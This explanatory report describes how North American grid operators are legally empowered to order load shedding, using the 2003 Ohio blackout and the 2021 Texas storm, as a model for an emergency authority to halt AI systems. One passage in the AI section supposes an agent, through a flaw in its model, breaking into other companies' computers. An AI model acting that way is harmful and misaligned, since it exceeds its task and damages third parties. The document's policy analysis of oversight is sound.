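# Emergency halt authority for AI, modeled on electric grid operators

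## What is load shedding, and who orders it?

Load shedding is deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid from failing. In North America, each power company can do this on its own lines, but a regional body called the reliability coordinator can also order it. The companies are separately owned, and some are rivals, but they must obey the order within minutes. The order can cover firm load, meaning customers who never agreed in advance to lose power. In February 2021, during a cold spell in Texas and the south-central United States, operators shed 23,418 megawatts (MW) of firm load. That was the largest such event in US history, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees grid reliability. For scale, the grid that covers most of Texas had a record winter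 demand that year of 69,871 MW.

Some people who worry about AI accidents want one body to be able to order rival companies that build and run AI to stop their systems in an emergency, much as one body can order rival power companies to cut off their own customers. Judging whether this could work requires first understanding what authority over the grid consists of, and much of that follows from the physics of electricity.

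### Why supply and demand must match

A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants must at every moment produce what customers are drawing, plus what is lost along the way. North America has four main grids, or interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. In each, the conventional generators all spin in step, so NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) treats an interconnection as a single large machine. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is the industry-funded body that writes and enforces grid reliability standards.) That machine's speed is the grid's frequency, which operators hold close to 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Frequency rises when plants produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less.

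The grid's frequency wobbles slightly all day. The danger comes from suddenly losing a big power plant or the line that carries its output. Customers keep drawing as much power as before, and for the first few seconds the missing energy comes from the heavy rotating parts of the remaining generators. Engineers call this stored energy of motion inertia. As the generators give it up, they slow down and the frequency drops.

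How fast it drops is a matter of simple arithmetic. Take an illustrative system with 60,000 MW of generating capacity online and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. The inertia constant is the time for which a generator could deliver its full rated power from its rotation alone; typical plants fall between 2 and 7 seconds. The system therefore stores 4 × 60,000 = 240,000 megawatt-seconds. Now 1,500 MW of generation fails. The rotating machines lose 1,500 megawatt-seconds in the first second, about 0.6% of their store. Rotational energy goes with the square of speed, so a small percentage loss of energy costs half that percentage in speed, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from:

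60 × 1,500 / (2 × 4 × 60,000) ≈ 0.19 Hz per second

If nothing else happened, frequency would reach 59.5 Hz in a little under three seconds. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the example of a smaller system that loses one of its thirty 1,000 MW plants. Frequency in that system falls by 0.26 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. It falls more slowly on a bigger grid because the grid has more spinning mass, while its largest plant is usually not much bigger.

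Many electric motors slow along with the grid and draw less power, which adds about 0.4 seconds in the laboratory's example. More importantly, most power plants have governors, devices that detect the drop in frequency and feed more steam, fuel or water to the turbine. A governor can help only if its plant was running below full output, and governors only stop the fall. Control rooms then bring frequency back to 60 Hz over the following minutes, partly by software and partly by hand. An interconnection loses a generator on most days, and customers rarely notice.

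When power plants have too little spare output to cover a shortage, the grid's frequency falls and their generators slow down. Running too slowly can damage a generator, so protective equipment disconnects it. NERC (2019) warned in a filing that such disconnections could lead to widespread blackouts. Each plant that disconnects leaves a larger shortage for the others, so the frequency falls faster and more plants disconnect.

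Texas came near this point in February 2021. S&P Global (2021) reported that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds. Bill Magness, then chief executive of the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), said more generating units would have tripped if the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes. He told ERCOT's board that the whole system could then have shut down, with damaged units and a much slower return of power.

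### Relays and orders

Disconnecting customers closes the gap between electricity supply and demand by reducing demand. There are two ways to do this, and they differ mostly in speed.

Automatic under-frequency load shedding needs no order. Relays, which are switching devices spread across the grid, measure the local frequency and open circuits when it falls past a set value. In most of the United States, they disconnect the first block of customers at 59.5 Hz, and in Texas at 59.3 Hz. If the frequency keeps falling, they disconnect further blocks at lower settings. The relays act within seconds at most, and often within a fraction of a second, which is faster than any control room could respond. Most control-room systems collect readings from the grid every two to six seconds, so in the illustrative case above the frequency could pass 59.5 Hz before an operator's screen had refreshed. Engineers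 make the decision long beforehand, when they choose the settings and the circuits.

Manual load shedding begins with an order from a person and takes minutes. It suits emergencies that build slowly, such as an overloaded power line or a cold night on which plants fail one after another. Operators cut off some customers early, hoping to keep the frequency away from the levels at which relays start to disconnect customers automatically and then generators disconnect themselves.

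Manual and automatic load shedding must be coordinated. If operators manually cut the same circuits that the relays are set to cut, the relays will have nothing left to disconnect when the frequency drops sharply. Cutting too much load is also a risk because the surplus generation pushes the frequency up, and generators in the Western Interconnection start to disconnect at 60.5 Hz.

### Who does what when load must go

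Four kinds of organization take part in load shedding. The reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a wide region and has the highest operating authority there. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal within its territory, hour by hour, mainly by telling power plants how much to produce. Texas and Quebec have one balancing authority each, while the Eastern and Western grids have many. The transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in an area. The local utility owns the neighborhood poles and wires and deals with customers. One organization may hold several of these roles. ERCOT, for example, is both reliability coordinator and balancing authority, as is the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States.

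The Midwest Reliability Organization's (MRO's) *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)* gives the fullest plain account of how an order travels between them. MRO is one of six regional bodies that work with NERC. The article's three authors all held senior posts in grid operations.

The order usually starts with the reliability coordinator or the balancing authority, whose staff use real-time models of the grid to work out how many megawatts of load to cut. They then divide the total among the companies by percentages fixed in advance, so nobody has to negotiate shares during an emergency. For example, if the total is 1,000 MW and a company's share is 12%, it must cut 120 MW.

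Each company receives its load-shedding figure as an operating instruction, a real-time command that it must carry out, with narrow exceptions. Mandatory reliability standards give the command legal force. The command arrives through an electronic system with an alarm, and the company must confirm it so that the sender knows the right number got through.

The next step depends on the company's equipment. Some transmission operators can only open large lines, which darkens a whole district at once. Others can switch individual neighborhood circuits, or have the local utility do so. Their plans must account for critical customers such as hospitals. In many control rooms, software shows how much power each circuit in the plan is currently carrying. The operator selects enough circuits to meet the required reduction and confirms the action. After a set time, the software can restore the first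 group and cut another, which is why the public calls the practice rolling blackouts. The company then reports how much load it shed, and the coordinator checks that the reported total matches the need.

When a whole balancing area is short of power, many companies across the area cut load, usually in rotation. An overloaded line requires cuts in one place, by the few companies whose customers are drawing power through it. Transmission operators may also shed load on their own initiative in a local emergency, so the coordinator's authority supplements theirs.

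The companies rehearse all this in regular drills and on simulators. MRO credits this practice for how quickly companies in its region shed load during the February 2021 storm. It concedes that operators had considerable warning of that storm. It expects drills to help just as much in an emergency with almost no warning, but the 2021 event can't confirm that.

### What it would mean to halt an AI system

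An instruction to "halt" an AI system is much more ambiguous than an instruction to shed 120 MW, because an AI system has several parts, often controlled by different companies.

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers using huge amounts of data and, for the largest models, many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code. A training run is one large project that its owner can identify, while inference runs all the time, for many customers at once and often in many buildings.

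The company that trains a model is its developer, and those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier developers. A deployer uses a model in a product or service. For example, a bank that builds its customer help line on a developer's model is a deployer, and it may have no copy of the model, only a connection to it over the internet. Compute providers own or rent out the data centers where training and inference run. As on the grid, one company can fill more than one role. Google trains models, sells products built on them and owns data centers. Many smaller developers rent nearly all of their computing.

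AI agents and open-weight models complicate any halt. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little human involvement. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it and send the results to a supplier. The model that chooses the next step may run in a developer's data center while the software that carries out the step runs on the customer's own machines. Stopping the model keeps the agent from choosing new steps, but it does not recall an email the agent has sent or end a program it has started. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot switch those copies off.

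A halt order is a binding command to stop or restrict an AI system, whoever issues it, and such orders could require quite different actions.

| What the order requires | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Changes to the model's parameters; the developer can normally resume later from a saved copy | Every model already in use |
| Stop a model answering | Inference, and with it the products and agents that depend on the model | Training of new models; copies outside the order's reach |
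| Cut one user's access | That customer's use of the model | Everyone else's use; the same customer's use of a rival model |
| Withdraw a model | The developer's offer of the model to customers | The developer's own internal use, unless the order covers it; published copies |

An order may stop a model from answering for ten minutes. Withdrawing the model lasts longer, and customers have to move their products to another model and do whatever rewriting and testing that requires. An order may also demand less, such as cutting off a model's internet access while letting it continue to answer questions.

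The choice matters because the kinds differ greatly in how much they disrupt and how many systems they reach. Suppose an agent working for one customer begins breaking into other companies' computers. If the customer told it to, closing that customer's account may be enough, and nobody else loses service. If the cause is a flaw in the model, agents working for thousands of other customers have the same flaw, and closing one account leaves them running. Stopping the model for everyone would stop those agents, at least where the developer controls the copies, but it would also shut down the bank's help line and every other service built on that model. If the dangerous system is still in training, neither step stops it. It also matters which company receives the order, because a developer, a deployer and a compute provider can each switch off different things.

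## What gives a reliability coordinator the power to order load shed?

A reliability coordinator's power comes from a standard that the electricity industry drafted and the federal government made binding. Under a law Congress passed in 2005, FERC put NERC in charge of writing grid standards. One of those standards, which FERC approved, requires power companies to obey their reliability coordinator. The law itself does not mention reliability coordinators or load shedding.

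### From voluntary guides to federal law

For about four decades the companies followed common operating rules by choice. Utilities formed an informal committee in 1962 to write operating guides. After a blackout in the Northeast in 1965, the industry set up the National Electric Reliability Council, NERC's predecessor, which could not punish anyone. First and Faugust (2025) write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that the council relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both are lawyers at FERC, but they wrote in their own names.

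Peer pressure worked to some extent, because one company's failure could black out its neighbors. But in the late 1990s, as competition spread through the industry, a federal task force and a panel convened by the council both called for mandatory rules. The council's board approved draft legislation in 1999, but several bills that included it failed. The August 2003 blackout created the political support the idea had lacked, and Congress adopted the industry's draft almost word for word.

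The new law, section 215 of the Federal Power Act, took effect on August 8, 2005. It splits the work between a private body and a public one, as FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains. FERC certifies a single "electric reliability organization" to write the standards, and that organization must be independent of the companies it regulates. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order the organization to write one on a particular problem, but cannot write or amend a standard itself. Once FERC approves a standard, every user, owner and operator of the "bulk-power system" in the contiguous United States must comply. The term covers the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable.

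FERC certified NERC in July 2006. NERC had already submitted 107 standards, most of them the old voluntary guides in a new form. FERC approved 83 of them in March 2007 and asked for more information about the rest. The 83 became mandatory that June.

Section 215 excludes equipment used for local distribution, but many of the switches that cut off customers are on local lines. FERC addressed this in 2006 by ruling that a company that owns local lines can still be a "user" of the larger grid and must then follow the relevant standards. An ordinary retail customer is not a user, so a load-shedding order binds the company that opens the switch, not the customer.

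NERC keeps a registry that lists companies by function, such as transmission operator or generator owner. Each standard specifies the functions it covers, so a company's listing determines which standards bind it. First and Faugust put the recent total at more than 1,800 companies, after a push to register wind and solar plants. A company that objects to its listing can appeal to NERC and then to FERC. About 35 have appealed since 2007.

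Some data centers may soon join the list. Coyne (2026) reports in *Standards Update* that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards and registration criteria for large computing loads by December 31. Coyne is chief of staff at Texas RE, a regional body that, like MRO, enforces NERC's standards.

### The duty to obey

The standard IRO-001 creates the coordinator's authority. Its fourth version, IRO-001-4, is in force, and Coyne's August 2026 list of standards with future effective dates contains no replacement. IRO-001-4, which NERC sent to FERC in *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015), has only three requirements.

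Under the first requirement, the coordinator must act to protect the reliability of its area, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. A coordinator that sees a threat to reliability and does nothing therefore violates the standard.

The second requirement is that transmission operators, balancing authorities, power plant operators and local utilities comply with those instructions. A company may decline only if it physically cannot carry out the instruction, for example because a switch will not open, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. There is no exception for an order that costs the company money, helps a rival or that the company thinks is a mistake. A company that relies on a legal or technical requirement must be able to produce a copy of it afterward.

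Third, a company that cannot perform an instruction must inform its coordinator. The requirement sets no deadline, but the standard's table of violations refers to informing the coordinator "upon recognition" of the inability. A company that waits therefore risks a violation. It also puts the rest of the grid at risk, because the coordinator has to find the missing megawatts elsewhere.

The duty to obey a reliability coordinator applies at all times. An earlier approach limited it to "reliability directives", a term for emergency commands. FERC replied that a coordinator's directives should be mandatory in ordinary conditions too, and NERC switched to the broader term "operating instruction". In a crisis, therefore, nobody has to settle whether an emergency exists before deciding whether to obey.

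### Making an order work within minutes

A company with a legal duty to obey a load-shed order also needs to know which customers to cut off. Another standard, EOP-011, therefore requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to keep an emergency plan, which the reliability coordinator reviews. The plan must include manual load shedding that is fast enough for the emergency and overlaps as little as possible with the circuits on automatic relays.

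The version in force, EOP-011-4, took effect in October 2024, although companies have until April 2027 to meet some of its requirements, including several on automatic load shedding. This version reflects a lesson from the February 2021 storm. Many power plants burn natural gas, and the equipment that supplies the gas may need electricity, so cutting off the wrong circuit can shut down a plant and worsen the shortage. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) describes protecting such gas facilities as essential.

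Coordinators also share a scale of alerts, which only they can declare. NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, an earlier version of the standard, defines three levels. At level 1, all available generation is in use. At level 2, a balancing authority can no longer meet its expected needs and is using measures such as cutting off customers who agreed to it in advance. At level 3, cuts to firm load are imminent or under way. A coordinator can go straight to level 3 if conditions change quickly. Coordinators use the alerts to inform neighboring operators and prompt them to offer help. Under IRO-001, the duty to obey a coordinator does not depend on an alert.

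The people who give and receive these orders work in shifts around the clock and hold NERC certificates, which require passing an exam and continuing training. They need the authority to act without first getting an executive's approval. The reason, according to NERC's now-retired standard *Load Shedding Plans*, is that an operator short of generation or transmission capacity must be able to shed load rather than risk an uncontrolled failure of the whole interconnection.

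The recipient of a spoken order repeats it back, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. If a coordinator orders 300 MW and the recipient repeats "200", the coordinator can correct the error within a few seconds.

The pre-set percentages that divide up a cut are the last piece of preparation. Consider three companies, A, B and C, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. Shares often follow the amount of demand each company serves, so suppose that their customers are using 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 MW. The coordinator finds that the area is 1,000 MW short and issues the order:

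| Company | Demand before the order | Share | Required cut | Demand after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 MW | 50% | 500 MW | 9,500 MW |
| B | 6,000 MW | 30% | 300 MW | 5,700 MW |
| C | 4,000 MW | 20% | 200 MW | 3,800 MW |

Each company loses 5% of its demand. Suppose a faulty switch lets B cut only 250 MW. On a natural reading of IRO-001, B is excused from the 50 MW it physically cannot cut, but it must still cut the other 250 and tell the coordinator about the shortfall. The companies report a total of 950 MW, so the coordinator has to find another 50 MW. If it splits that between A and C in proportion to their shares, A cuts about 36 MW more and C about 14 MW more.

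Besides saving time, fixed shares remove the need to bargain during an emergency. Every company on the grid benefits when any one of them sheds load, so each would prefer that the others did it and would have a reason to hold out in a negotiation. Because the percentages are already settled and each company reports its actual cut, a company that does less than its part is easy to spot.

### What disobedience can cost

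Breaking a reliability standard can lead to a fine. The 2005 law set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, and separate legislation requires FERC to adjust it for inflation. By August 2026 the maximum was $1,584,648, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. NERC's penalty guidelines listed a lower maximum of $1,291,894 when First and Faugust wrote in 2025.

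The regional bodies handle most enforcement cases. A company gets notice and a chance for a hearing, and NERC then files any penalty with FERC, which can uphold, change or cancel it. The penalty takes effect no sooner than 31 days after the filing. FERC can also bring its own cases. This process is too slow to force a reluctant company to act during an emergency, so penalties have to work as a deterrent.

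The largest penalty cases have followed blackouts. Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty over a 2008 blackout that began with a fault at one of its substations. Of that, $10 million went to NERC, $10 million to the US Treasury and $5 million to improvements on its own system. The area's reliability coordinator paid $350,000, so the body that gives the orders can be penalized too. After a 2011 blackout in the Southwest, settlements imposed $37.9 million in penalties, of which $27.65 million went into reliability improvements. FERC's inquiry into that blackout focused on poor planning, coordination and awareness of grid conditions. These cases show that a serious violation can lead to large penalties, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to a company that refused an order to shed load.

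A big utility could absorb a fine of $1.6 million a day. Its stronger reason to obey is that a grid collapse would black out its own customers and could damage its power plants.

### Contracts, Texas and Canada

Section 215 and IRO-001 require companies to obey, but much of the detail is in other documents. In much of the country, a regional grid operator such as the Southwest Power Pool runs the high-voltage network for the companies that own it. Its control over their lines comes from agreements they signed and from its tariff, a set of terms and prices on file with FERC. The load-shedding percentages are typically in operating manuals and regional plans. Contracts or tariffs also identify the customers who pay less in return for losing power first.

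Utilities can even choose their coordinator by contract in some places. In the West, California's grid operator sells reliability coordination to utilities in several states, and the Southwest Power Pool offers a competing service. A utility there can change coordinators, but it has to obey its current one.

Texas is a partial exception to federal control. Its separate grid has few links to the others, so FERC largely doesn't regulate its wholesale electricity prices. Section 215 still applies, so Texas companies must follow NERC's standards, and Texas RE checks that they do. State law also requires power companies to follow the operating rules of ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and puts ERCOT under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission of Texas. A company that ignored an ERCOT order to shed load could therefore face enforcement action from both federal and state regulators.

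FERC has no authority in Canada, where the provinces are mainly responsible for electric reliability. They recognize NERC as a standards body but bring its standards into force through their own laws and rules. New Brunswick, for example, adopted the duty to obey as IRO-001-4-NB-0, which took effect in October 2017, according to the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*. Ontario applies NERC's standards through the rules of its electricity market. Operators in both countries therefore follow largely the same standards, under the authority of different governments.

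### The Energy Secretary's emergency powers

The US Energy Secretary can also give orders to power companies in an emergency, under two other parts of the Federal Power Act. Under the older one, section 202(c), if the Secretary determines that an emergency exists, such as a shortage of electricity or fuel, the Secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power, or to connect their systems temporarily, without first holding a hearing. These orders are usually meant to increase the supply of electricity, for instance by letting a plant run when pollution limits would otherwise keep it off. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

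In May 2025 the Department of Energy used section 202(c) to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date, and it later renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general disputed that there was any emergency. Because the section lets the Secretary decide whether an emergency exists, the Secretary can use it to issue orders that look more like energy policy than crisis management.

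Congress added the second power, section 215A (*Critical electric infrastructure security*), in 2015. It has the narrower purpose of dealing with cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The Secretary can then order any emergency measures they consider necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid. The wording is broad enough to include load shedding. An order expires after 15 days unless the President issues a new finding.

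Both powers belong to political officials, who must make a formal finding before they act. A reliability coordinator doesn't need one. The person who orders load shedding is usually a shift worker in a control room, looking at readings from the grid and following a plan the companies already have.

### Who writes the rules

Most of the people who draft NERC's standards are volunteers from the companies that will have to follow them. NERC posts each draft for at least 45 days of public comment and then holds a ballot. The voters fall into ten groups, including transmission owners, generators, large and small customers, and government bodies. At least 75% of those who signed up must vote, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favor. The weighting is meant to keep one group from outvoting the others. NERC's board, whose members may have no financial ties to the industry, can then adopt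 or reject the standard but not rewrite it. The process usually takes a year or more.

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that this system of self-regulation has outlived the conditions that justified it. The paper accepts that self-regulation worked tolerably when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the electricity business. A utility could then recover the cost of reliability from its customers, with a profit on top, and everyone knew whom to blame for a failure. Competition has since blurred that responsibility. The shift to wind, solar and batteries also requires knowledge that the older companies may lack, and it may threaten their business. Macey and colleagues argue that NERC favors those companies and that its outdated standards help entrench fossil fuels, so they want more direct government oversight.

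The three and a fourth law professor, Alexandra Klass, have also described NERC and the regional grid operators as "dominated by entrenched, large industry players", according to pv magazine's *Give distributed resources a greater role in grid reliability* (2024). An opinion article in Utility Dive called for more public representation on their boards and suggested that Congress consider making FERC itself responsible for reliability.

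The main argument for the existing model is that the people who run the grid know which rules are workable. Even Macey and colleagues regard this expertise as the strongest point in NERC's favor. Power companies also have a reason to police one another, since one company's carelessness can cause a blackout on another's lines. A private organization can also win recognition in Canada more easily than a US agency could. First and Faugust add that the industry does not have the final say, because every standard needs FERC's approval and FERC can demand new ones. They are FERC lawyers describing their own employer's work, but FERC does have these legal powers.

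The critics' case is mostly about how NERC is handling a changing mix of power plants, and doesn't depend on any objection to coordinators ordering load shed. But it does raise the question of whether companies can block a rule they dislike. One recent example is EOP-012-3, a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold, which did not get enough votes in the industry ballot. NERC's board adopted it anyway in April 2025, under a special rule for standards that respond to a regulator's demand, and it took effect in the United States that October. Ontario's market rules have no such exception, according to *Enforcement Dates*, published by the province's grid operator, IESO. The failed ballot therefore kept the standard out of force there, and the previous version remains in effect until a new one with Canadian provisions is ready.

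## Why was no load shed in Ohio before the 2003 blackout?

On August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area where about 50 million people lived. It cut off 61,800 MW of demand, more than two and a half times the firm load that operators shed in February 2021. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Cleveland lost all four of its water pumping stations, according to WKSU, a public radio station in northeast Ohio.

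For an hour before the blackout, the trouble had stayed on the lines around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy, the utility there, could have cut power to some customers, and investigators later concluded that a large enough cut might have prevented the blackout. Nobody ordered one, perhaps because nobody had the authority, nobody knew a cut was necessary, or nobody had a quick way to make it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, both for the grid and for any other emergency shutdown authority.

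### An hour of line failures

FirstEnergy ran the grid and balanced supply and demand in its part of northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 such territories between Manitoba and Kentucky. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, had a different coordinator, PJM.

August 14 was an ordinary warm day, but Cleveland was short of local generation. Two large units that normally supported the city were already out of service, and a third, Eastlake 5, shut down at 13:31. By 15:00 FirstEnergy's customers were using about 12,080 MW, and the company was importing 21% of that. The lines into Cleveland and Akron were carrying more power than usual, though still within their limits.

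Under the N-1 criterion, a power grid must always be able to lose its most important line or generator without overloading the rest. The rules in 2003 gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to get back to that condition. FirstEnergy stopped meeting the criterion at 15:05, when the high-voltage Harding-Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped, meaning protective equipment disconnected it. FirstEnergy had let the tree grow too tall; the line was carrying only 44% of its rated load and had not sagged unusually low. The company had until about 15:35 to relieve the remaining lines. Instead, it lost two more to trees, and each loss pushed more power onto the rest.

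| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin trips | FirstEnergy gets no alarm; MISO receives data on the switches that opened but does not connect it to the line |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper trips | FirstEnergy gets no alarm; MISO notices an overload and calls FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton trips for the last time | AEP and PJM are still discussing how to relieve it |
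| By 15:59 | Twelve lower-voltage lines have failed | FirstEnergy knows its system is in trouble but declares no emergency |
| 16:06 | Sammis-Star trips | The blackout begins to spread beyond northern Ohio |

Sammis-Star was the last high-voltage route from eastern Ohio into northern Ohio. Although no tree touched it, the line was so overloaded and its voltage so low that its protective equipment disconnected it as if there were a short circuit. Power then surged onto lines in neighboring areas, which tripped in turn, and within seven minutes more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade of this kind once it starts, so any order to shed load had to come before 16:06.

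### What each control room knew

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, about 50 minutes before the first of these lines tripped. Nothing warned the operators that it had stopped, so the lack of alarms seemed normal. The two computers running the software also failed, at 14:41 and 14:54, and automatically paged the company's computer staff. The staff restarted one of them at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

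The rest of the system kept collecting mostly accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the line outages by checking their screens one at a time, but they had no reason to think they should. They also lacked the kind of wall map of the grid that many other control rooms had, which would have shown the outages at a glance.

FirstEnergy's operators still received warnings by telephone. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about the Star-South Canton line, which had tripped and reconnected itself five minutes earlier. The operators saw no sign of this and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, with confirmation from equipment at its own end of the line, and the operators again said they saw no sign of a trip. The Perry nuclear plant called three times between about 15:35 and 15:46. On the second call, its operator said, "I don't know how much longer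 we're going to survive."

At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Around 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The operators were still unsure whose problem it was. When PJM called at 15:56 to warn that the Sammis-Star line was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it and thought that AEP must have lost some major equipment. FirstEnergy's emergency limit for the line was also more than 20% higher than the one its neighbors and the coordinators were using.

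MISO should have provided a second check, but its main monitoring tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. One, a state estimator, combines readings from across the grid with a mathematical model to work out the flow on every line. A second program uses the result to test what would happen if a given line or plant failed. At 12:15 the state estimator produced a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute cycle, corrected the error, forgot to switch the cycle back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then the estimator was failing because the model wrongly showed another line, in PJM's territory, as working. MISO got a good result by hand at 15:41, and automatic operation resumed two minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

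MISO had another tool for monitoring key groups of lines, but it relied on outage reports that companies did not have to update in real time. According to NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), with current data MISO could have used this tool to see the danger as early as 15:10. That would have given MISO and FirstEnergy nearly an hour to respond.

AEP and PJM saw part of the problem. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to relieve the Star-South Canton line by cutting 350 MW of scheduled power sales between companies. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators wanted to know why this one was so large. Neither organization realized that the Hanna-Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier. The request would have done little good anyway, because Star-South Canton was mainly carrying power for local customers. Cuts to scheduled sales also usually take 30 to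 60 minutes to work, and the line tripped six minutes after AEP asked.

### How much load would have had to go?

The task force found that by about 15:46, only dropping at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand in the region. Changing the output of power plants alone would not have been enough. Reconnecting the failed lines might have helped, but they could have touched the trees and failed again.

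The figure comes from a computer model of the grid, in which cutting 1,500 MW reduced the load on the Sammis-Star line from 120% of its rating to 101%. It also raised the voltage at one end of the line from 90.8% of its normal level to 95.9%, just above the 95% the investigators considered the safe minimum.

The task force cautioned that by 15:46 it may already have been too late for even a large cut to make a difference. This is not entirely consistent with a later passage in its report, which concludes that a 1,500 MW cut at any time before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the blackout. Alison Silverstein, a FERC official who worked on the investigation, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* (2004) that if FirstEnergy had cut that much, "it would have been a local Ohio problem."

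Other estimates were higher. The task force's interim report, from November 2003, gave a range of 1,500 to 2,500 MW and noted that the amount was rising rapidly. NERC calculated that operators would have had to shed 2,000 MW after the Star-South Canton line failed at 15:41, or 2,500 MW after a substation failure in Akron at 15:59. The safest reading is that 1,500 MW was the minimum and that the amount needed grew with every line that failed.

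An earlier cut could probably have been smaller. The task force modeled cuts of 500 MW and 1,000 MW before 15:41. Neither was certain to keep the Star-South Canton line from tripping, because there was a tree beneath it and it had already tripped more than once. But the modeling indicated that shedding load at that stage would have prevented the Sammis-Star line from tripping later and contained the damage.

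### Authority, awareness and means

FirstEnergy's operators shed no load, even though they had the authority to do so. NERC's operating policies, which were still voluntary, gave them the power and responsibility to cut firm load when the system's security required it, and they did not need MISO's permission.

MISO's authority over FirstEnergy was less clear. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners and was not covered by its tariff, so the task force concluded that MISO lacked the authority over FirstEnergy that NERC's policies required a coordinator to have. But the task force also concluded that MISO should have issued directives anyway, and elsewhere listed it among the organizations with authority to order emergency action. MISO never ordered a cut, so nobody knows whether FirstEnergy would have complied, argued or refused. NERC could not have fined it for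 refusing. AEP and PJM had some of the best information about the overloads but no practical way to relieve them across company boundaries.

Ignorance is enough to explain why nobody acted in the first 40 minutes. FirstEnergy did not know its lines were failing, and MISO did not understand what the failures meant. NERC put FirstEnergy's lack of awareness first among the causes of the blackout, ahead of overgrown trees.

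Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the last 20 minutes, because by 15:45 FirstEnergy's staff knew that something was badly wrong, though not exactly what. They still did not declare an emergency or try to shed load. The company had no specific criteria for declaring an emergency. Its operators had learned on the job, had never been through a major disturbance and had no simulator training. An operator in that position has to recognize an unfamiliar emergency and decide to black out customers within a few minutes, while the phones are ringing.

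FirstEnergy also lacked a fast way to shed load. Its load-shedding plan, updated every year, was meant for rolling blackouts during energy shortages. The control room could operate few of the necessary switches remotely, so much of the switching required sending people to the equipment. Some utilities had relays that cut load automatically when local voltage dropped, but Cleveland and Akron had none. Ohio's under-frequency relays only started to act at 16:10:39, more than four minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, because the original problem was overloaded lines and low voltage in one area, not a general shortage of power.

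NERC found that FirstEnergy had no adequate means of reducing load, automatic or manual. It classed this as a "deficiency" rather than a cause because it used "cause" only for failures that were necessary for the blackout and together were enough to produce it.

That ranking is reasonable for the hour as a whole. If FirstEnergy had understood its situation at 15:05, it would have had time to send out crews and might have needed a much smaller cut. The ranking is less convincing for the final 20 minutes. Nobody ordered cuts mainly because the operators were unaware of the danger, but even a well-informed operator who ordered 1,500 MW of cuts at 15:46 would probably not have got them in time with FirstEnergy's equipment. MISO's doubtful authority mattered less that day, but it could have been decisive if MISO had seen the danger and FirstEnergy had disagreed.

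### What the investigators wanted changed

The task force made 46 recommendations. The one it considered most important was that Congress make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations, which Congress did in the 2005 law. The task force also recommended clearly defining normal, alert and emergency conditions and specifying what coordinators and local operators may do in each. NERC told MISO to check whether its agreements with member companies let it direct emergency actions, including load shedding.

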